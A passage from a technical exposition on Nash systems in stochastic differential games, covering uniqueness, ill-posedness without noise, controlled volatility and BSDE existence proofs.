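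In two dimensions, this is enough for Hölder continuity. Magnifying a function on the plane does not change its energy, so if the energy in a small ball is small, it stays small after magnification, and the quadratic terms are then too weak to create a singularity. In n dimensions, magnification instead preserves r^{2−n} times the energy in a ball of radius r. For example, the map x/|x| in three dimensions is discontinuous at the origin, even though its energy in a ball of radius r around the origin is 8πr, which tends to zero with r. Dividing that energy by r gives 8π at every scale. A logarithmic estimate does not supply the missing power of r.

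### Uniqueness of the solution

Suppose (u^1, ..., u^N) and (v^1, ..., v^N) both solve the Nash system with the same α and have bounded gradients. Suppose also that each H^i(t,x,p) is locally Lipschitz in p. The difference of the Hamiltonians is then at most a constant times the difference of the gradients, so one can write it as a linear expression in the latter. The functions w^i = u^i − v^i therefore solve

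∂_t w^i + ½ tr(s sᵀ D²w^i) + Σ_j c^{ij}(t,x)·∇w^j = 0, w^i(T,x) = 0,

with bounded coefficients c^{ij}. The functions w^i = 0 are one solution. The claim is that there is no other bounded one.

Comparison is unavailable, but the smoothing estimate does the job. Take s to be the identity matrix again, let |c^{ij}| ≤ K, and let G(τ) be the largest |∇w^i| over all players and positions when time τ remains. Since the terminal data are zero,

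G(τ) ≤ √(2/π) N K ∫_0^τ (τ − r)^{−1/2} G(r) dr.

Over the last τ_0 units of time, the largest value of G is thus at most 2NK√(2τ_0/π) times itself. If τ_0 < π/(8N²K²), this factor is less than 1, so G must be zero. Then w^i solves an equation without a source term and is zero too. The same argument applies to the preceding τ_0 units, and we reach time 0 by repeating it finitely many times.

The argument also works for quadratic Hamiltonians, because it only uses the values of p that the two solutions take. Addona and colleagues prove a more general linear result, which also allows unbounded coefficients. Under their conditions, the size of a bounded solution is at most an exponential factor times the size of its data, so the solution is zero when the data are zero.

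A Hamiltonian can be continuous in the gradients without being Lipschitz. If player 1 has running cost ¼(a^1)⁴ and the drift is a^1 + a^2, then a^1 = −(p^1)^{1/3} whenever this value is in the permitted range. Player 2's Hamiltonian then contains the term −p^2 (p^1)^{1/3}, which is infinitely steep at p^1 = 0. The existence theorem still applies if the actions and costs are bounded, but this proof of uniqueness does not.

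### Uniqueness of the equilibrium

If the action sets are compact, the data bounded and the terminal costs Lipschitz, every feedback equilibrium comes from a solution of the Nash system, so results about the system carry over to the game. This follows from the linear theory. In any equilibrium in measurable feedback rules, each player's cost function solves a linear equation with bounded coefficients, so it has a bounded gradient. For almost every (t,x), each player's action must minimise that player's Hamiltonian, since otherwise the player could improve the rule on a set that the state, driven by the noise, reaches with positive probability. The actions therefore form an equilibrium of the static game almost everywhere.

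If the static game has only one equilibrium for every value of the gradients, the actions equal α and the cost functions solve the Nash system. If the H^i are also locally Lipschitz, the system has only one solution, so there is only one feedback equilibrium, up to changes on sets of measure zero. The game with action costs (a^1)² and 2(a^2)² and bounded action intervals satisfies both conditions. With unbounded actions, the gradient bound is no longer automatic, so this result excludes a second equilibrium with bounded gradients, but not one whose rules grow with x.

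A game with a unique feedback equilibrium can have other equilibria in other classes of strategy. The flocking game, for example, has an open-loop equilibrium that differs from its feedback equilibrium and cannot be found from the Nash system.

If the static game has several equilibria, the uniqueness theorem applies separately to each Lipschitz choice of α, and different choices usually lead to different solutions. A continuous choice may not exist, and then the first existence proof also fails. Indifference has similar effects. In the game above where player 1 has no costs, any feedback rule for player 1, together with player 2's best reply, is an equilibrium. Mannucci's theorem accordingly establishes existence but not uniqueness.

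Even a small game can have a continuum of equilibria. In the earlier game with drift a^1 a^2 and actions in [−1, 1], where both players minimise E[X_T], the players can use the static equilibrium (0, 0) until some time t_0 and (1, −1) afterwards. Both value functions equal x − (T − t_0) before t_0 and x − (T − t) after it. Their gradients are therefore always 1, as these static equilibria require, and neither player can gain by deviating. Varying t_0 from 0 to T gives feedback equilibria with every expected cost between x_0 − T and x_0, where x_0 is the starting point.

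## Games without noise, with partial noise and with controlled noise

Setting s = 0 in the Nash system removes the second derivatives and leaves first-order Hamilton-Jacobi equations:

∂_t u^i + H^i(t, x, ∇u^1, ..., ∇u^N) = 0, u^i(T,x) = g^i(x).

The existence theorems for nondegenerate noise all rely on the smoothing that the second derivatives provide. Without this smoothing, the problem is often ill-posed, meaning that a solution fails to exist, is not unique, or does not depend continuously on the terminal costs.

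### Agreement and conflict on a line

Bressan and Shen (2004), in *Semi-cooperative Strategies for Differential Games*, study two players who push one state along a line. In terms of costs, their example is

dX_t = (a^1_t + a^2_t) dt, J^i = g^i(X_T) + ½ ∫_0^T (a^i_t)² dt.

Player i uses a^i = −p^i, where p^i = ∂_x u^i. Write τ = T − t for the remaining time. Differentiating the Hamilton-Jacobi equations in x gives equations for the slopes:

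∂_τ p^1 + (p^1 + p^2) ∂_x p^1 + p^1 ∂_x p^2 = 0,

∂_τ p^2 + p^2 ∂_x p^1 + (p^1 + p^2) ∂_x p^2 = 0.

Small disturbances travel at the characteristic speeds p^1 + p^2 ± √(p^1 p^2), which are the eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix. If both players want to move the state in the same direction, the slopes p^1 and p^2 have the same sign and the speeds are real and distinct. The system is then hyperbolic, like the wave equation, and small disturbances move without growing. If the players want to move the state in opposite directions, the speeds are complex.

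Take g^1 = x and g^2 = −x. The players push against each other with equal force, the state stays where it is, and the slopes are 1 and −1. Now add small functions w^1 and w^2 to the value functions and neglect their products. This gives

∂_τ w^1 = −∂_x w^2, ∂_τ w^2 = ∂_x w^1,

and therefore ∂_ττ w^1 + ∂_xx w^1 = 0. This is Laplace's equation, which behaves well if one prescribes the solution on the whole boundary of a region. Terminal costs instead prescribe everything on one edge. If w^1 = ε sin(kx) and w^2 = 0 at the terminal time, then

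w^1 = ε cosh(kτ) sin(kx).

For k = 100 and ε = e^{−10}, about 0.000045, this formula gives a ripple with a height of about 11,000 when the remaining time is 0.2. More generally, if ε = e^{−√k}, the ripple in the terminal cost and all its derivatives tend to zero as k grows, but the ripple's height at every earlier time tends to infinity. The linear equations hold only while the ripple is small, so this calculation illustrates the instability but does not prove how large the true solution becomes.

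The growth comes from a feedback between the players. Suppose player 1's cost becomes slightly steeper near some point, and player 1 pushes down harder there as a result. Player 2, who wants to go up, now does worse near that point, so pushes up harder just above it and less hard just below it. This raises player 1's cost above the point and lowers it below, making it even steeper. Shorter ripples have larger differences between neighbouring points, so the feedback acts faster. If the players want to go the same way, player 1's extra effort helps player 2, the feedback changes sign, and the ripple travels instead of growing.

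This kind of conflict is common in applications. In Bressan and Shen's opening example, two companies advertise to win market share from each other, so one wants the state to rise and the other wants it to fall.

### How noise limits the growth

In general, if the characteristic speeds are m ± ic, a ripple of frequency k grows at rate c|k|, without bound in k. Noise of strength s adds a diffusion term with coefficient ν = s²/2, which damps the ripple at rate νk². The net growth rate is

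c|k| − νk² ≤ c²/(4ν),

with equality at |k| = c/(2ν). Ripples with frequencies above c/ν decay.

For c = 1, the largest rate is 0.5 when ν = 0.5, the value for standard Brownian motion, and 25 when ν = 0.01. Over one unit of time, these rates multiply a small error by 1.6 and about 7 × 10^10, respectively. Both factors are finite, consistent with the existence and uniqueness theorems for every positive noise level. But a game with little noise can be well-posed and still so sensitive that nobody could measure its costs accurately enough to predict the players' actions.

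### More than one dimension

Let the same two players push a state in R^n. A ripple in the direction of a unit vector ξ has characteristic speeds

(p^1 + p^2)·ξ ± √((p^1·ξ)(p^2·ξ)),

where p^1 and p^2 are now gradients. If these are not parallel, some direction ξ has p^1·ξ < 0 < p^2·ξ, and the speeds are complex. Let θ be the angle between the gradients. The worst direction has c = √(|p^1||p^2|) sin(θ/2). For gradients of length 1, this is 1 if the players want opposite things, 0.71 if their gradients are perpendicular, and 0.09 if they disagree by only 10 degrees. The instability disappears only if the players agree exactly on the direction.

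Bressan and Shen conclude that in two or more dimensions such games are generically ill-posed, meaning ill-posed for all but exceptional gradients. Bressan (2011) refines this result in *Noncooperative Differential Games*. If each player contributes separately to the drift and the costs, the problem is generically ill-posed in two or more dimensions. If the players' actions interact, some two-dimensional games are hyperbolic, at least locally, but the problem is again generically ill-posed in three or more dimensions.

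Giving each player a private state does not remove the ill-posedness. If two players each control their own position on a line, the expression under the square root becomes (∂_2 u^1)(∂_1 u^2) ξ_1 ξ_2, which is negative for some choice of the signs of ξ_1 and ξ_2. The deterministic game is therefore ill-posed wherever each player's cost depends on the other's position.

Zero-sum games avoid this problem, even though their players' interests are completely opposed. Bressan shows that the terms coupling the two equations vanish in this case. Player 2 chooses the action that is worst for player 1, so a small change in that action has no first-order effect on player 1's cost, and the feedback described above does not arise. The example with g^1 = x and g^2 = −x is not zero-sum, because each player's cost includes their own effort.

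Linear-quadratic games can also have equilibria without noise, but these equilibria may be unstable. In the flocking game, for instance, the feedback rule does not depend on the strength of the noise and remains an equilibrium without any. Bressan points out that one can solve the Riccati equations for a short time even when the underlying problem is ill-posed. The method considers only quadratic value functions, which contain no ripples, so it cannot detect the instability. *On the Stability of the Best Reply Map for Noncooperative Differential Games* (2012) gives a simple linear-quadratic game whose equilibrium rules are unstable under nonlinear perturbations.

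### Letting the noise tend to zero

For a single HJB equation, one can add a little noise, solve the equation and let the noise tend to zero. The solutions converge to the viscosity solution, which is the value function of the deterministic problem. Bressan and Shen tried the same approach on their one-dimensional game with conflicting players.

Constant slopes of opposite signs solve the equations at every noise level, but they are unstable. Near them, Bressan and Shen found periodic travelling wave solutions. Their frequency is close to c/ν, where growth and damping balance in the linear calculation. As ν tends to zero, the waves keep their height while their wavelength shrinks in proportion to ν. The players' rules then oscillate faster and faster in x, and converge only in the sense of averages. Bressan and Shen interpret the limit as a pair of chattering controls, which switch infinitely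 fast.

Small waves and the state move at nearly the same speed, so the state crosses the waves mainly because of the noise. The actions along a path therefore fluctuate at random, and faster and faster. The paper describes them as periodic in time because it compares a speed in remaining time with one in ordinary time. This sign error makes the waves and the state seem to move at different speeds.

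The waves are also unstable. Bressan and Shen show that for waves of small height, some disturbance with a period of twice the wavelength grows. In the linear calculation, this period corresponds to the frequency c/(2ν), where growth is fastest.

They conclude that, except in special cases, Nash equilibrium is not an appropriate concept for feedback strategies in deterministic games, since the model has "no predictive power". Their analysis supports the claim about prediction but does not rule out equilibria, which can still exist for particular terminal costs, such as the linear ones above.

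As an alternative, Bressan and Shen propose "semi-cooperative" strategies. At each instant, the players choose actions that neither could improve on without hurting the other, and that give both the same gain over the static Nash equilibrium. The characteristic speeds are then always real, which rules out exponential growth in k. Real speeds alone do not make a problem well-posed, however, because a ripple may still grow in proportion to k if the speeds coincide. Each player could also do better at any instant by deviating, so the agreement has to be sustained by something outside the static game, such as the prospect of losing the other's cooperation.

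### Deterministic games with an equilibrium

For games on a line, Bressan and Shen (2004), in *Small BV solutions of hyperbolic noncooperative differential games*, give conditions under which an N-player game is hyperbolic, meaning that its characteristic speeds are real and distinct. The equations for the slopes then have a weak solution, in which the slopes may jump, and this solution determines a feedback equilibrium. In the two-player example, this result covers the case where both terminal costs increase in x.

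Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz (2003), in *Existence and uniqueness of a Nash equilibrium feedback*, also allow conflicting players. Their dynamics are again dX_t = (a^1_t + a^2_t) dt, but the actions lie in [−1, 1] and there are only terminal costs. Such a game can have many equilibria, some of them bad. Suppose that T = 1 and both players have the same terminal cost, with a local minimum of 1 at x = 0 and a global minimum of 0 at x = 1. It is an equilibrium for both to steer towards the nearest local minimum. From 0, a player who tries to reach 1 alone fails, because the other steers back towards 0.

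Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz exclude such equilibria by requiring that, if some reachable final state is the best reachable one for both players, the equilibrium must achieve the corresponding costs. The same must hold if the game ends earlier, with the equilibrium costs at that time as terminal costs. They prove that an equilibrium with this property exists and that its costs are unique, for example when the terminal costs are continuous with finitely many local extrema. The equilibrium costs are generally discontinuous in the starting point, so joining equilibria on two successive time intervals does not always give an equilibrium on the whole interval. In the proof, Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz construct the solution explicitly, case by case, and they write that they have "absolutely no idea" how to do this in higher dimensions.

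Existence is easier to prove if players can remember and punish deviations. Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz recall that deterministic games with such players have equilibria from every starting point under Isaacs's condition, but usually infinitely many. In *Nash equilibrium payoffs for nonzero-sum stochastic differential games* (2004), Buckdahn, Cardaliaguet and Rainer prove that equilibrium payoffs exist for two-player games with noise.

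A game without a final time has no terminal costs to perturb. Bressan and Priuli, in *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, keep the dynamics dX_t = (a^1_t + a^2_t) dt, with unrestricted actions, and let player i minimise

∫_0^∞ e^{−t} ( h_i(X_t) + ½(a^i_t)² ) dt.

The value functions do not depend on time and solve the ordinary differential equations

u_i = h_i − u_1′u_2′ − ½(u_i′)².

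These equations have too many solutions. If h_1 = h_2 = 0, the players should do nothing, but u_1 = −½x², u_2 = 0 also solves the equations, even though no strategy can achieve a negative cost. Bressan and Priuli therefore admit only solutions that grow at most linearly and in which the state moves away from any kink in the value functions. They prove that every admissible solution gives a feedback equilibrium.

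If both costs h_i increase, with slopes between two positive constants, an admissible solution exists, and it is unique if the slopes vary little. When the players' interests conflict, with h_1′ and h_2′ close enough to constants κ_1 < 0 < κ_2, there is also exactly one admissible solution, provided κ_1 + κ_2 ≠ 0. But if the costs are exactly linear with κ_1 + κ_2 = 0, there are infinitely many.

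The reason lies in how the pair (u_1′, u_2′) changes as x increases. For linear costs, the constant pair (κ_1, κ_2) is a solution, and nearby solutions circle around it. If κ_1 + κ_2 ≠ 0, they spiral towards it in one direction of x and away from it in the other, where they eventually violate the growth condition. If κ_1 + κ_2 = 0, they follow closed loops and stay bounded, and each loop gives an equilibrium.

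In *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games with Non-Smooth Costs*, Priuli replaces the nearly linear costs with piecewise linear ones. The admissible solution is still unique when the players agree on the direction, but when they conflict there may be one, infinitely many or none. The lack of an admissible solution rules out only equilibria of this type, and Priuli takes it as a sign that the problem needs another solution concept.

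### Noise that misses some directions

A game has partial noise when the matrix s is nonzero but not invertible. The noise then damps a ripple with frequency vector k at rate ½|sᵀk|², which is zero for some directions of k.

Common noise is an important example. Let two players have dX^i_t = a^i_t dt + dW^0_t, with the usual quadratic effort cost and terminal costs X^2_T for player 1 and X^1_T for player 2. The noise moves both positions equally and leaves the difference y = x^1 − x^2 unchanged. In equilibrium nobody moves, and u^1 = x^2, u^2 = x^1. For small perturbations that depend only on the remaining time and y, the linearised equations are

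∂_τ w^1 = ∂_y w^2, ∂_τ w^2 = −∂_y w^1,

which again give Laplace's equation. The noise has no effect at all on these ripples, however strong it is.

Noise that misses some directions can also control the ripples. Suppose the players steer vehicles by choosing accelerations, and the noise disturbs every velocity but no position directly. One player's change of action affects the other only through velocities, so the growth rate is at most proportional to the size of the velocity component of k. The damping is proportional to the square of that size, so growth remains bounded. This calculation depends on whether the noise reaches every direction in which the players can push. It helps identify games in which ripples may grow without bound, but it does not prove that an equilibrium exists in the others.

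Few theorems are available for games without private noise. Cirant and colleagues study a Nash system that allows common noise, and they write that they know of no well-posedness result for it when the private noise is zero. For their games with private noise, they use monotonicity conditions on the costs, one of which reduces to convexity for a single player. It is unclear whether monotonicity alone is enough without private noise. They avoid the question by letting the private noise vanish slowly as the number of players grows.

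The verification theorem does not require nondegenerate noise. A smooth solution found by other means, as in linear-quadratic games, gives an equilibrium whatever the rank of s.

### Players who control the volatility

If actions also affect s, the second derivatives enter the static game. Lacker gives the general form of the resulting system. Player i's Hamiltonian becomes

h^i = b(t,x,a)·p^i + ½ tr(s(t,x,a) s(t,x,a)ᵀ P^i) + f^i(t,x,a),

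where P^i stands for D²u^i, and the equilibrium actions depend on all the gradients and all the second derivatives. The Nash system is then fully nonlinear. The existence proof for uncontrolled noise does not carry over, because freezing the actions now also freezes the volatility, which may be very irregular, and the gradient estimates are no longer available in general. Viscosity solutions do not fill the gap, since systems lack a comparison principle.

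Nondegenerate noise no longer guarantees stability either. Suppose two players can pay to change the noise in a one-dimensional state:

dX_t = √(1 + a^1_t + a^2_t) dW_t, J^i = E[ 0.4 X_T² + ½ ∫_0^T (a^i_t)² dt ],

with actions between −0.45 and 0.45, so that the variance rate is always at least 0.1. Both value functions have second derivative 0.8, and each player minimises 0.4a^i + ½(a^i)². The equilibrium actions are −0.4, and the variance rate is 0.2.

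Consider again a small ripple w, this time the same for both players. The existing noise smooths it at rate 0.1k². But where w curves upwards, the other player reduces the noise further, which lowers the cost there and deepens the trough. In the linearised equation, the two effects give

∂_τ w = 0.1 ∂_xx w − 0.2 ∂_xx w = −0.1 ∂_xx w.

This is the heat equation run backwards, and the ripple grows at rate 0.1k². For large k it grows faster than in the deterministic game, even though the noise never vanishes. Again, the linear calculation illustrates this but does not prove it.

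### Investors who compare their wealth

Controlled volatility also arises in finance, because an investor who buys more of a risky stock takes on more of its noise. In a game from Lacker's notes, reduced here to two investors, player i keeps a fraction a^i of their wealth X^i in a single stock and the rest in cash that earns no interest:

dX^i_t = a^i_t X^i_t (μ dt + s dW_t).

Here μ is the stock's average return and s its volatility. Player i maximises

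E[ (1/γ_i) ( X^i_T / (X^j_T)^{θ_i} )^{γ_i} ],

where j is the other player. The exponent γ_i < 1, γ_i ≠ 0, describes the attitude to risk, and θ_i between 0 and 1 is the weight on relative wealth.

If both fractions are constant, the logarithm of the ratio inside the expectation is normally distributed. Maximising the expected utility then amounts to maximising

μa^i − ½s²(a^i)² + ½γ_i s²(a^i − θ_i a^j)².

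Setting the derivative to zero gives the best constant fraction:

a^i = μ/(s²(1 − γ_i)) − (γ_i θ_i/(1 − γ_i)) a^j.

Lacker derives the same formula from the HJB equation, which also shows that if one investor holds a constant fraction, the other cannot do better by varying theirs. The first term is the optimal fraction for an investor who ignores the other, a classical result of Robert Merton.

Let γ_1 = ½, θ_1 = 1, γ_2 = 3/5 and θ_2 = 2/3, and choose μ = s². The two conditions become

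a^1 + a^2 = 2 and a^1 + a^2 = 2.5.

They contradict each other, so no equilibrium in constant fractions exists. If the players take turns choosing their best replies, player 1's fraction falls by 0.5 and player 2's rises by 0.5 in every round. Limiting the fractions to a bounded interval would stop this process and create an equilibrium, but the limits would determine its position.

If instead both players are like the first, the two conditions coincide, and every pair with a^1 + a^2 = 2 is an equilibrium. With fractions 1 + d and 1 − d, each player's expected utility is the same as if the ratio of their wealth to the other's grew with certainty at rate s²d². Both players therefore prefer equilibria in which their fractions are far apart, with one borrowing to buy stock and the other selling it short.

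Lacker's notes state that no equilibrium exists if γ_i(1 + θ_i) = 1 for one of two players. This is too strong, as the continuum shows. The conditions describe two straight lines, which meet at exactly one point unless the product of the two coefficients γ_iθ_i/(1 − γ_i) is 1.

In the contradictory case, the difficulty already appears in the static game. At time T the derivatives of the value functions equal those of the terminal utilities, and inserting them into the Hamiltonians gives the same two incompatible conditions. The generalised Isaacs condition therefore fails, and no equilibrium with bounded fractions can come from value functions that are smooth up to time T. Equilibria may still exist with nonsmooth value functions, with fractions that become unbounded near T, or with strategies that depend on the past.

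## Existence without solving the equations first

The existence proofs for nondegenerate noise first solve the Nash system and then derive the players' strategies from the solution. Most other existence proofs require less of the equations but still use estimates from the theory of partial differential equations. Only proofs based on threats avoid the coupled system altogether, and they establish a weaker kind of equilibrium.

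### Costs as backward equations

In the weak formulation, the state solves dX_t = s(t, X_t) dW_t under P_0, and a profile a of strategies changes the probability to P^a. Player i's expected remaining cost at time t is

Y^i_t = E^a[ ∫_t^T f^i(r, X_r, a_r) dr + g^i(X_T) | history up to t ].

Adding the cost already paid turns Y^i into a running forecast of one fixed quantity. Such a forecast changes only because of noise, so there is an adapted process Z^i with dY^i_t = −f^i dt + Z^i_t · dW^a_t. Since dW^a_t = dW_t − s^{−1}b dt, this is the same as

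dY^i_t = −h^i(t, X_t, p^i_t, a_t) dt + Z^i_t · dW_t, Y^i_T = g^i(X_T), where p^i_t = (sᵀ)^{−1} Z^i_t

and h^i is player i's Hamiltonian. This is a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE). It prescribes the final value of Y^i, and the unknown is the pair (Y^i, Z^i). To see why Z is needed, take the final value W_T² and no dt term. The constant process W_T² has the right final value but depends on the future. The solution is Y_t = W_t² + T − t with Z_t = 2W_t.

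If the value functions are smooth, Itô's formula gives Y^i_t = u^i(t, X_t) and p^i_t = ∇u^i(t, X_t). The BSDE itself involves no derivatives. Inserting the static equilibrium α from the generalised Isaacs condition couples the players' equations:

dY^i_t = −h^i(t, X_t, p^i_t, α(t, X_t, p^1_t, ..., p^N_t)) dt + Z^i_t · dW_t, for i = 1, ..., N.

A solution of this system gives an equilibrium. Let player i deviate to β, while the others keep their strategies as functions of the path. Let Y′ be player i's remaining cost after the deviation, and let E^β be the expectation under the new profile. Subtracting the equations for Y′ and Y^i gives

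Y′_0 − Y^i_0 = E^β[ ∫_0^T ( h^i(t, X_t, p^i_t, (β_t, α^{−i})) − h^i(t, X_t, p^i_t, α) ) dt ],

which is nonnegative by the Isaacs condition. This is the formula for the loss from the verification theorem, but no value function has to be smooth. The deviation β may depend on the whole past.

### Solving the coupled system

Étienne Pardoux and Shige Peng proved in 1990 that a system of BSDEs has exactly one solution if the dt term, called the generator, is Lipschitz in Y and Z. Games rarely satisfy this condition. In the earlier example with drift c(t,x) − a^1 − a^2, player 1 uses a^1 = p^1/2 over a range of gradients, so player 2's Hamiltonian contains −p^1p^2/2. Its slope in p^1 is proportional to p^2, which can be arbitrarily large. For a single equation, one can approximate the generator by an increasing sequence of Lipschitz generators, and the solutions increase to a limit by the comparison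 principle. This argument fails for systems because they have no such principle.

Said Hamadène, Jean-Pierre Lepeltier and Peng used compactness instead, for games with bounded coefficients. *Existence of Nash Equilibrium Points for Markovian Nonzero-sum Stochastic Differential Games* (Hamadène and Mu, 2014) allows the drift to grow linearly in x. It assumes compact action sets, nondegenerate noise and costs of at most polynomial growth. The Hamiltonians at the static equilibrium must be continuous in the gradients, which excludes many bang-bang games. The terminal costs need only be measurable, whereas the existence theorem for continuous α in the previous section required them to be continuous. A player's cost can therefore include a fixed penalty when X_T falls below a default level.

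The proof smooths and truncates the Hamiltonians to make them Lipschitz. The kth approximate system has a solution, and because future costs depend on the past only through the current state, it has the form Y^{i,k}_t = u^{i,k}(t, X_t), Z^{i,k}_t = v^{i,k}(t, X_t). Let F^{i,k}(t,x) be the approximate Hamiltonian evaluated at these functions. Then

u^{i,k}(t,x) = E[ g^i(X_T) + ∫_t^T F^{i,k}(r, X_r) dr | X_t = x ].

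Uniform estimates give a subsequence along which F^{i,k} converges weakly, in the sense of averages over the state started from x_0 at time 0. Since u^{i,k}(t,x) is an average of F^{i,k}, it converges at each point. Applying Itô's formula to the squared difference of two approximate solutions then shows that the processes Z^{i,k} converge strongly. This allows one to pass to the limit in the nonlinear Hamiltonian, for which weak convergence is normally not enough.

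The average that defines u^{i,k}(t,x) is over the state started from x at time t, not from x_0 at time 0. The proof therefore needs the first distribution to have a sufficiently integrable density with respect to the second, a property that Hamadène and Mu call L^q-domination. They derive it from Aronson's bounds, a theorem about linear parabolic equations that confines the density of the state between two Gaussian functions. The BSDE proof thus still relies on a parabolic equation, but it uses density estimates for a single linear equation instead of gradient estimates for the Nash system. Hamadène and Mu say that Hörmander's condition is sufficient for domination, but they assume the stronger condition of nondegenerate noise.

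An unbounded drift also complicates the change of probability. If s = 1, b = x and the state starts at 0, the weight that defines P^a has mean 1, but its square has infinite mean once T exceeds about 0.62. By a result of Haussmann, the weight still has a finite moment of some order greater than 1, which is enough because the costs have finite moments of every order.

*Multidimensional Infinite-Horizon Markovian Backward Stochastic Differential Equations with Continuous Coefficients* (Hamadène, Shi and Wu, 2026) extends the method to infinite-horizon games. The state has a linear drift that pulls it back towards the origin, so its moments stay bounded for all time. Costs need not have an exponential discount factor, and one player's action may affect how another's enters the drift. However, the existence theorem requires the generator's growth in Z to be bounded by a coefficient β(t) with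 ∫_0^∞ β(t)² dt < ∞. In a game this coefficient reflects how strongly the players can push the state, so their influence has to fade over time. A permanent push would change the long-run average of the path, and some events would then have positive probability under one of P^a and P_0 but zero probability under the other.

### Quadratic costs

With unbounded actions and quadratic effort costs, the generator grows quadratically in Z. Magdalena Kobylanski proved in 2000 that a single quadratic BSDE has a solution whenever its final value is bounded. Christoph Frei and Gonçalo dos Reis showed in 2011 that this fails for systems. A system of their type is

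dY^1_t = Z^1_t dW_t, Y^1_T = ξ,

dY^2_t = −( |Z^1_t|² + ½|Z^2_t|² ) dt + Z^2_t dW_t, Y^2_T = 0.

Let M_t = ∫_0^t (T − r)^{−1/2} dW_r, stop M when it reaches 2 or −2, and let ξ be the stopped value. The noise in M becomes so strong near T that M is certain to stop before T. The bounded solution of the first equation is the stopped process, and ∫_0^T |Z^1_t|² dt has the same distribution as the time τ that a Brownian motion takes to leave [−2, 2]. The mean of e^{cτ} is finite only for c < π²/32 ≈ 0.31, so E[e^τ] is infinite. If the second equation had a solution, then by Itô's formula the process exp(Y^2_t + ∫_0^t |Z^1_r|² dr) would have no drift. Since this process is positive, its mean could not exceed its starting value, so E[e^τ] ≤ exp(Y^2_0) < ∞, which contradicts E[e^τ] = ∞.

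If instead ξ = g(W_T) with g Lipschitz, then |Z^1| is at most the Lipschitz constant of g, so Y^2 exists. A bounded final value is therefore not enough to guarantee that a system has a solution, because existence also depends on how regular that value is.

Xing and Žitković (2017), in *A Class of Globally Solvable Markovian Quadratic BSDE Systems and Applications*, prove existence when all randomness comes from a state X with nondegenerate noise. The coefficients of X are bounded and Lipschitz in x. The generator F(t,x,y,z) is continuous and satisfies a slightly relaxed form of Bensoussan and Frehse's structural condition. The terminal function g is locally Hölder continuous and grows more slowly than |x|². Finally, there must be vectors c_1, ..., c_K that positively span R^N and satisfy

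c_k · F(t,x,y,z) ≤ l(t) + ½|c_kᵀz|²

for an integrable function l. This last condition bounds the solution in advance. It rules out the Frei-dos Reis system: at least one c_k has a positive second component, and one can choose z with c_kᵀz = 0 and make the left-hand side as large as one likes. If g is bounded, a weaker condition suffices, in which the right-hand side may also contain c_kᵀz multiplied by a term of linear growth in z.

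The main tool is a function h for which h(Y_t) has a drift of at least |Z_t|² − k, with k under control. Taking expectations then bounds the energy E∫|Z_t|² dt. An exponential function works for a single equation, and the structural condition supplies a suitable h for systems. A local version bounds the energy in a small ball by C times the energy in the shell around it. Adding C times the inner energy to both sides bounds the inner energy by C/(C+1) times the energy of the larger ball. Repeating this on smaller balls shows that the energy decays like a power of the radius, which leads to Hölder continuity. This argument, called hole-filling, comes from the theory of elliptic equations. Xing and Žitković carry it out with Itô's formula and need no bound on the gradients.

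One of their applications is the game with drift a^1 + a^2 and running costs ½|a^i|² + θ a^1·a^2 + F^i(x). They obtain an equilibrium for every θ ≤ ½ except −1, and for every θ > 1, if the F^i are bounded and the terminal costs are bounded and locally Hölder continuous. The simple lower bound on u^1 + u^2 in the previous section required |θ| ≤ ½ because it had to hold for all pairs of actions. The weaker condition only has to be checked for gradients with p^1 + p^2 = 0, where a^1 = −a^2 and the players' combined effort and coupling costs are (1 − 2θ)|a^1|², which is nonnegative for all θ ≤ ½. For ½ < θ < 1, both players are rewarded for pushing against each other, and the theorem does not apply.

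Xing and Žitković also solve a finite-horizon game in which players minimise the expected exponential of their cost. With a fixed final time and bounded costs, they do not need the small constants that Bensoussan and Frehse required.

These equilibria are in the weak formulation. In the strong formulation, one also has to solve the state equation under the equilibrium rules. Veretennikov's theorem guarantees a solution if the resulting drift is bounded, but when actions are unbounded, the rules are bounded only if the gradients are. Jackson therefore returns to the partial differential equations to bound the gradients. Starting from Xing and Žitković's Hölder estimate, he shows that they are at most C(T − t)^{−1/2−ε} for every ε > 0, and bounded up to time T if the terminal costs are Lipschitz. This gives an equilibrium in bounded feedback rules for the previous section's games with separate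 drift terms and running costs, provided that the terminal costs are bounded and Lipschitz and each player's minimiser is continuous and grows at most linearly in the gradient. The drift terms may grow linearly in the actions, and the running costs quadratically.

### Costs that depend on the past

A player's cost may depend on the average or maximum of a price, not only on its final value. The BSDE and the verification argument still make sense because they don't require costs to depend only on the current state, but the compactness proof does. If F^{i,k} depends on the whole path up to time r, the expected cost after a given history is an average over paths that begin with that history. Viewed from time 0, these paths have probability zero, so domination fails and weak convergence gives no information about any particular history.

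Jackson and Žitković (2022), in *Existence and Uniqueness for non-Markovian Triangular Quadratic BSDEs*, solve some path-dependent systems with quadratic growth. They assume that the spanning condition above holds, that the data depend smoothly on the noise, and that the ith generator grows less than quadratically in z^j for every j > i. They apply the theorem to a two-player game whose asymmetry produces this triangular form.

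Their proof differentiates the system with respect to the noise, which gives linear BSDEs with unbounded coefficients. A single equation of this kind is well behaved if the expected remaining energy of its coefficients is bounded, but a system may not be. Jackson and Žitković build a counterexample from a martingale M that starts at 0 and ends at π or −π with equal probability. The point at angle M_t on the equator of a sphere always ends at the same place but moves before then. A bounded martingale in flat space cannot move if its final value is fixed, but this process is still a martingale on the sphere because the equator is the sphere's equivalent of a straight line. Writing the process in coordinates gives a linear system of two BSDEs with final value zero and a nonzero solution.

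### Randomised actions

In 1992, Vivek Borkar and Mrinal Ghosh returned to Nash's fixed-point argument, but let player i choose a probability distribution π^i(x) over actions in each state x. The drift and the running costs are then averages over these distributions. Players can approximate such a relaxed strategy by switching rapidly between actions.

Suppose costs are discounted at rate ρ over an infinite horizon. With the others' strategies fixed, define the occupation measure μ of player i as the discounted share of time that the state and the player's action spend in each set of pairs (x,v). The player's cost is ∫ f^i dμ / ρ, which is linear in μ. Applying Itô's formula to e^{−ρt}φ(X_t) gives

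∫ ( ρφ(x) − b(x,v)·∇φ(x) − ½ tr(s sᵀD²φ(x)) ) μ(dx,dv) = ρφ(x_0)

for every smooth φ that vanishes outside a ball. These constraints are linear too, so the player minimises a linear function over a convex set. If the action set is compact and the coefficients are bounded and continuous, the set is also compact, because discounting keeps the mass from escaping to infinity. The conditional distribution of actions given the state turns μ back into a randomised feedback rule.

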